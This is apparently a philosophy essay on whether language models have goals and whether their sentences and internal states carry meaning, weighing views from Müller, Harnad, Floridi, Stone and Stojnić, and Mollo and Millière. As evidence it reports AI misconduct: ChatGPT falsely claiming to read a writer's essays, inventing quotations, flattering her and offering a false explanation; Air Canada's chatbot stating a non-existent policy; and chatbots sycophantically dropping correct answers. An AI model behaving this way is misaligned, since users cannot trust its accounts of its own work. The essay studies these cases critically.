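These last two interventions detect only goals that a system represents. To look for goals without content, an experimenter could change what the outcome does for the system. Suppose a biologist stops some bacteria from digesting a sugar, leaves their sensors intact, and supplies enough energy from another source to keep them swimming. She compares them with bacteria that get the same supply and can still digest the sugar. If both groups swim towards the sugar equally well, their movement depends on detecting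 it and not on what it currently does for them. If only the bacteria that can digest the sugar swim towards it, its benefit to them helps control their movement, and nothing inside them has to represent that benefit. Barandiaran and colleagues chose as their model agent a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism in this way. The experiment can't be done with the wall-following robot, because staying near the wall does nothing for it.

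## Language models as a test of the positions

A bacterium plausibly has a goal but has nothing that looks like a word. Language models raise the opposite difficulty. They learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, and their output seems to be about ferries, presidents and proteins, and is often true, but philosophers disagree about whether they have any goals. If a language model can mean something without having goals, Müller's conclusion is false. If it can't, anyone who agrees with Müller has to explain why people learn so much from its sentences.

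### Three kinds of system

The name "language model" covers at least three kinds of system. Suppose someone wants to know when the last ferry leaves for an island.

A *text predictor* is a network trained only to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm compares each guess with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. Given "The last ferry leaves at", the trained network may add "six" because an old timetable appears on many websites.

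A chatbot starts as a text predictor, which engineers then train further on people's ratings of its answers or on some other reward. Koch notes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that without this further training, a network might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany.

An *agent* is a chatbot that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser. For example, a traveller asks an agent to get her to an island that night. It tries to book the six o'clock ferry. When the website rejects the booking, the agent finds the new timetable and books the five o'clock ferry instead.

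Only the text predictor is plausibly free of goals. After training, it assigns probabilities to the next token and does nothing to correct a bad guess. The chatbot has at least a selected function, since training kept whatever earned high ratings. When the agent falls short, it finds another way to the same result, so it has a goal in a modest sense and would probably meet Bennett's unity condition. But the traveller chose that result, so Müller could deny that the goal is the agent's own.

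The sentence on the screen is also different from the network's internal states, the patterns of numbers that produced it. Like a recorded station announcement, the sentence could mean something in English even if nothing inside the machine is about ferries. The argument for goals concerns original meaning, so it could still hold even if every sentence a chatbot produces is meaningful.

### Does a sentence need an intention behind it?

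Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences language models produce mean nothing, because words get their meanings on each occasion from a speaker's intentions and language models have none of the right kind. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. Her listeners' natural interpretation would make it true, so her intention must determine which kind of bat her word refers to.

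They extend this to all words. Any string of marks could have meant anything, so a speaker has to be using one set of conventions. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" may be talking about a car in British English or footwear in Canadian English. The speaker need not think about which conventions she is using. It is enough, for example, that her concept of the flying mammal, rather than of the sports equipment, explains why she says "bat".

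According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a language model plays this role. Software splits the text into tokens for efficiency, regardless of which pieces have meanings. Each token gets a number, and "bat" gets the same number in a text about caves as in one about baseball. The same kind of network could process amino acid sequences, and nothing in a language model records that its data are words.

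This part of their case is weak, because the two senses of "bat" share a vector, or list of numbers, only when they enter the network. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that later stages use the surrounding words to compute a different vector for each occurrence. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" in one direction and those near "din" in another, because this improves the predictions. This gives the network internal states that distinguish the two meanings, though it doesn't give the network an intention.

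Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why language models' sentences seem meaningful. They compare the sentences to tracks an ant leaves in the sand that happen to look like English. A passer-by may read the tracks as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning* and think it can still teach people things. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and gets a sentence about bats, it makes sense for her to read "bat" as the name of an animal.

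Stone and Stojnić reply that criticism of chatbots assumes that their output has real meaning. In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It produced the sentence "I am actually reading them—every word" and then quoted lines that were not in her essays. On Stone and Stojnić's view, people can call these sentences false only if the sentences mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the sentences are false under their ersatz meaning, which makes the argument less decisive.

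A slip of the tongue is harder for them to explain. Someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." What she said is false, and she would lose the point in a quiz, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Stone and Stojnić explain that speakers unconsciously select items from a mental lexicon and can select the wrong one. The item selected determines which word the speaker has used, and the word's meaning is determined by its history, which goes back through other speakers to whoever coined it.

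Their account also handles Sita, who selected the word for the mammal. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the quiz contestant's concept of a cat explains her remark. They can add that conventions prevent "rats" from meaning cats, but then it is unclear why the remark is false rather than meaningless.

Stone and Stojnić conclude that a chatbot produces real words because it selects items it acquired from earlier uses of those words. They compare it to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules. They don't think chatbots intend to communicate. Reward training scores strings of text and may favour the word "yes" whatever it conveys in context. In their view, turning a chatbot into an agent by adding search results, step-by-step reasoning and other features doesn't change this, because the same scores still guide its choice of words.

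### Names and where they come from

Koch uses Kripke's causal theory to reach a similar conclusion about names. In one example, Martha has spent years on a remote island and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but she can still ask about him because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him.

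Kripke required each new speaker to *intend* to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. Koch argues that the intention matters only because it secures continuity, and that the design of a language model's training does this too, by making the model use names as the texts do. A random letter generator that happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher" would have no such connection to Kripke.

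Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name Muhammad. If the name's reference depends on the main source of the texts that contain it, a chatbot that tells a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. This is a problem for a theory that gives each string of letters a single source. It is less serious for Koch, who can say that the name in the chatbot's answer continues the chain from the customer's own message.

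Inherited reference can't explain new names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe that person. It invented "Marion Starlight" and described someone who helped lead the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald inferred that GPT-4 must have intended it to. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who writes the same description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and misremembering the facts. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre. This is plausible, although some readers may feel that the friend has described Barras badly.

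Other philosophers put more weight on the public language. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words refer if the model belongs to a linguistic community in which those words refer. Jumbly Grindrod argued in 2024 that linguistic meaning depends on an existing language, so a system's words can have linguistic meaning even if the system fails the tests for thought.

Another proposal is that a system's output gets its meaning from the system's makers. This works well for older programs that turn weather data into a written forecast, since the engineers decided which words should report which data. But Stone and Stojnić point out that no engineer decides what a chatbot's "that" or "those pieces" will refer to. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) discusses a case that also counts against the proposal. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved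 customer about a refund policy that the airline did not have. Nobody at the airline had intended to announce such a policy, yet the message stated one, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, because it preserves what Carson meant. They deny that a language model preserves meaning in this way. If another community's texts had exactly the same statistics as English texts but its words meant different things, a network trained on those texts would end up with the same settings as one trained on English and produce the same strings.

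That is true, but, like Dennett's example of the vending machine in Panama, it shows only that the settings alone do not determine the meaning. Koch and the others say that meaning depends on where the words came from, and the two networks got their words from different communities. The best conclusion is therefore that the outputs are usually meaningful even if the machine has no goals or intentions. Müller can accept this, because the chains of use run back to people who had both.

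### Does feedback make a participant?

Reto Gubelmann argues that chatbots' words have more than inherited meaning. According to Floridi and colleagues, he holds that feedback training lets chatbots take part in some norm-governed linguistic practices, so their words have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense of meaning as use. The argument applies to chatbots and agents but not to text predictors, which are trained without human feedback on their output.

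Floridi and colleagues answer that people *use* chatbots within their practices but that chatbots don't participate in those practices. The network does not understand a low score as a reason, cannot consider whether to accept it, and is not responsible for what it produces. Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT supports their view. After she complained, ChatGPT produced an apology and a promise of an honest explanation, but the explanation was also false. Someone who had taken on a commitment would have been expected to check the explanation.

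But feedback training closely resembles the way adults train Sellars's child to say "red" before she can understand any reason for it. If a chatbot is in the same position, neither it nor the child is a full speaker yet. Floridi and colleagues need to explain why the child can become one and the chatbot can't. They say that participation requires conscious agency, which Sellars doesn't mention in his account of the early stage.

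In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad objects that norms of use concern only how well a tool works. Harnad argues that to understand words and mean what one says, one must be able to detect and interact with the things the words refer to. Harnad adds that consciousness is probably necessary too, but doesn't claim to be able to explain why.

### What training selects

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask about the internal states as well as the sentences. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world:

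- The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state *because* carrying this information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the texts. The chain linking a ferry to a language model passes through timetables and travel blogs, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books. They concede that a text-trained model differs substantially from animals because it depends entirely on such chains.

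*The Vector Grounding Problem* uses chatbots in its main argument for the second condition. When engineers reward accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, so training preserves internal states that carry information about the world. This gives the states a standard of error without giving the chatbot a goal. The argument doesn't imply that the chatbot understands anything, a question the paper sets aside.

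Language models also provide more tentative evidence that prediction alone is sometimes enough for semantics. Researchers have found that networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the position on the board and affect which moves they predict. This case is unusually favourable because a network can work out the position from the moves so far, which completely determine it. Text usually doesn't determine the facts it describes in this way; sentences about a ferry, for example, don't determine when it leaves.

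*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses the selection condition against Mollo and Millière. It argues that the states of a text predictor represent which words occur together, since that is the information that improves its predictions. It adds that further training shifts what the states represent towards what people *believe*, as expressed in their texts and their ratings of answers.

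A small example shows how much depends on the source of the reward. Suppose engineers train a chatbot on 100 factual questions and the raters share a misconception about ten of them. An internal state could track the facts or the raters' beliefs:

| What the state tracks | Answers the raters approve | Answers that pass a check against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | 90 | 100 |
| The raters' beliefs | 100 | 90 |

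Training on ratings favours the second state, while training on checks favours the first. If the raters were never wrong, both states would do equally well, and the training history could not distinguish between them, just as a frog's history cannot distinguish between flies and small dark things.

There is evidence that ratings have this effect. Stone and Stojnić cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, and that raters often preferred a convincing answer that supported a user's mistake. So the ICML paper's challenge is strong when the reward depends on people's opinions, but weaker when a program supplies it, for instance by running the model's code. Whether the code works doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

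One could still say that the state represents only the *checker's* verdict. This is again the problem of distal content, which also arises for frogs.

The selection condition may also admit too many systems. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Mollo and Millière's summary for a philosophy blog, pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and that people judge the success of both controllers and chatbots. Mollo and Millière could accept, as Millikan would, that such controllers represent a little, or they could require more than selection. They can't exclude the controllers on the grounds that people chose the standard of success, because people chose it for the chatbot too.

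### What people use the system for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, bases the standard on people's purposes. An AI system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it for something. A part's function is to do whatever helps the system serve that purpose, even if nobody knows the part exists.

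The abstract compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contributed to that by forming plates. Similarly, if people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, and an internal state helps by carrying information about ferry times, then carrying that information is the state's function. When the state fails to carry it, it misrepresents.

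Suppose the chatbot answers one of the ten questions on which the raters were wrong by repeating their misconception to someone who wants the facts. If training on ratings determined the content of the state behind the answer, that state may correctly represent what the raters believed, but if deployment determines it, the state misrepresents the facts. According to the abstract, the second view suits researchers who study the insides of models, since they usually want to know why a system fails at its present task.

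Deployment functions are awkward when a system is deployed for a purpose other than accuracy. Stone and Stojnić suggest that ChatGPT's flattery of Guinzburg served to keep her talking. If the company had deployed ChatGPT for that purpose, a state that helped to produce a false compliment would have performed its function. Users have their own purposes, so the same state could serve the company's purpose but not the user's.

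The account also gives the machine only derived meaning. A state's content changes when people put the system to a new use, as happened with the vending machine in Panama. That may be the right view of artefacts, but it doesn't show that a system without goals can have *original* meaning, because the standard of correctness still comes from its users' goals.

### Testing whether words connect to scenes

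If training has given content to an internal state, researchers might hope to find that state and see what it does. Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025, in an experiment that Floridi and colleagues describe. Wu's team gave networks two kinds of token, one for the surroundings, such as a scene or caption, and one for the words that someone uses. A network therefore couldn't predict the word "horse" just by repeating the token for a horse in the scene.

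They measured the *surprisal* of each word, which is higher the less probable the network considers it:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Suppose a network gives "horse" a probability of 1/16 after an unrelated scene and 1/4 after a scene with a horse (the figures are invented). The surprisal falls from 4 bits to 2. If how often the two tokens occur together accounts for only half a bit of this drop, the other 1.5 bits need another explanation. Wu and colleagues found such an unexplained gain in both text-only networks and networks that process images. They traced it to components in the middle layers that collect information about the scene and pass it to the point where the network predicts the word. Disabling some of these components raised the surprisal and made performance worse.

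The experiment shows that the network *uses* the information. Taddeo and Floridi could not show this for FOTOC, whose symbols made no difference to what it did. But the experiment can't distinguish misrepresentation from accurate representation of something else. Suppose a picture of a small fox makes the network more likely to predict "cat". The middle components may have wrongly represented a cat, or may have correctly represented a small furry animal with pointed ears. Disabling them would lower the probability of "cat" in either case.

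A training history might supply the missing standard, and so might the network's use, but measuring surprisal does not.

### Circumventing the problem or cheating

Floridi and colleagues argue that no such experiment could show that language models have solved the grounding problem. In their view, the models *circumvent* it by using texts whose authors had already connected words to the world through perception, action and the exchange of reasons. A photograph doesn't change this, because it is also a representation that people made.

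They define the standard for a good answer in terms of what people could learn from reliable sources. If h is a user's situation, an answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An answer is sound if every proposition the user reads in it is one that a well-informed person could also draw from the sources. For example, if the sources give light, carbon dioxide and water as the main inputs for photosynthesis, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a *hallucination*, because the sources don't support including soil. An answer that repeats an error in the sources is false but not a hallucination. A refusal to answer is always sound, because it contains no propositions.

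This gives a clear standard of error, but only for the answer as a user interprets it. It doesn't require anything inside the model to be about photosynthesis, so it is compatible with both Müller's view and the view that the outputs get their meaning from a public language.

Floridi and colleagues also reply to Mollo and Millière. They accept that some internal states may track features of the world but call this tracking "parasitic" on what people have already done. On their view, the models learn that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. But the same could be said of a child who has read it in a book. The difference has to lie in the child's other dealings with the world, such as seeing buildings and visiting cities, and Floridi and colleagues need to explain how these help the child's belief about a distant city refer to it.

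Their treatment of robots and agents is hard to reconcile with Floridi's earlier theory. They say that a robot processes representations of sensor data and lacks the experience people have, and that search results and other tool outputs are only more content. But Taddeo and Floridi thought FOTOC's sensors, motors and internal states were enough for a first kind of meaning. An agent that deletes a file also goes into an internal state when it acts. Floridi could reply that the agent has already learned human words, so the Z condition excludes it. That would explain why the agent doesn't solve the grounding problem, but not why its states lack the meaning FOTOC's have.

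Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, agrees that the models are parasitic but calls what they do cheating rather than circumventing. A person first learns some categories directly, by trial and error with corrective feedback, until she does the right thing with the right kind of thing. She can then learn further words from definitions. Studies of dictionaries suggest that about 1,000 directly learned words could be enough to define all the rest. A language model has learned none of its words this way, so it can't use definitions as she does and relies instead on an enormous set of crib notes.

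People can learn from a language model even if its words aren't grounded. Harnad points out that the words in a definition have to be grounded for the learner, but not for the source. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn about zebras from a chatbot, a dictionary or a person. We can therefore explain how people gain knowledge from language models without assuming that the models mean anything.

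Harnad's requirement is about ability, so a robot that could do everything a person can do with horses, cups and words would meet it. Mollo and Millière mention recent models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements, and so selects some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. They say that a body adds nothing if it only carries out a language model's commands.

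Software agents are harder to classify. "File" refers to something an agent can open, copy and delete, and training can correct the agent when it deletes the wrong one. Harnad would probably reply that this is not sensorimotor learning. But if grounding depends on doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, an agent may have begun to ground a few words about computers, though far fewer than 1,000.

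### What each position has to say

The next table applies the positions to the three systems. It is about original meaning, except in the rows for deployment and shared practice. Several verdicts are extrapolations because the positions predate the systems.

| Source of the standard | Text predictor | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own goals (Müller) | No meaning | No meaning, unless reward training creates goals | Possible, if the task becomes its own goal |
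| Self-maintenance (Bickhard) | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning, unless it has to act to stay in existence |
| Selection (Mollo and Millière) | Perhaps, in closed domains such as board games | Yes, about whatever the reward depended on | The chatbot's contents, and more if training rewarded whole tasks |
| Deployment | None until someone uses it | Depends on its use | Depends on the task |
| Shared practice | Its words have public meanings | Its words do too, and it may resemble a beginner | Could take part if it can answer for what it says |
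| Sensorimotor learning (Harnad) | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning without a robot's abilities |

The table has no row for anti-normativists because they deny only that correctness involves an "ought". They still need a theory of reference, and could take one from Koch for a model's sentences or from Mollo and Millière for its internal states.

Language-model agents challenge Müller's position the most. He could dismiss a traveller's instructions to an agent as he dismissed the rewards of Steels's robots, but he would then have to explain why a protozoan's goals are its own and an agent's are not. If he answered that only the protozoan has to keep itself alive, his position would depend on self-maintenance and face the difficulties that brings.

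Selection theorists have a different problem with agents. An agent may combine several models with a memory, a search tool and a planning program, and Mollo and Millière ask which of these has the content. If a model learned from old websites that the ferry leaves at six, but a separate memory holds the new timetable with a five o'clock departure, it is unclear whether the agent as a whole represents the ferry as leaving at five, at six or both.

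Comparing two agents with different training would show where some of the positions disagree. Suppose one company rewards its agent whenever a website accepts a booking, and another rewards its agent only when the traveller reaches the island. Both agents are told to book a ferry there, and both book one that the operator has cancelled, because the website hasn't been updated. On the selection account, the first agent's internal state may have been accurate, since training selected it for tracking what the website would accept, but the second agent's was false, since training selected it for tracking which ferries would sail. On the deployment account, both states were false, because both travellers wanted to cross. Müller would have to ask whether either agent was trying to get its traveller to the island.
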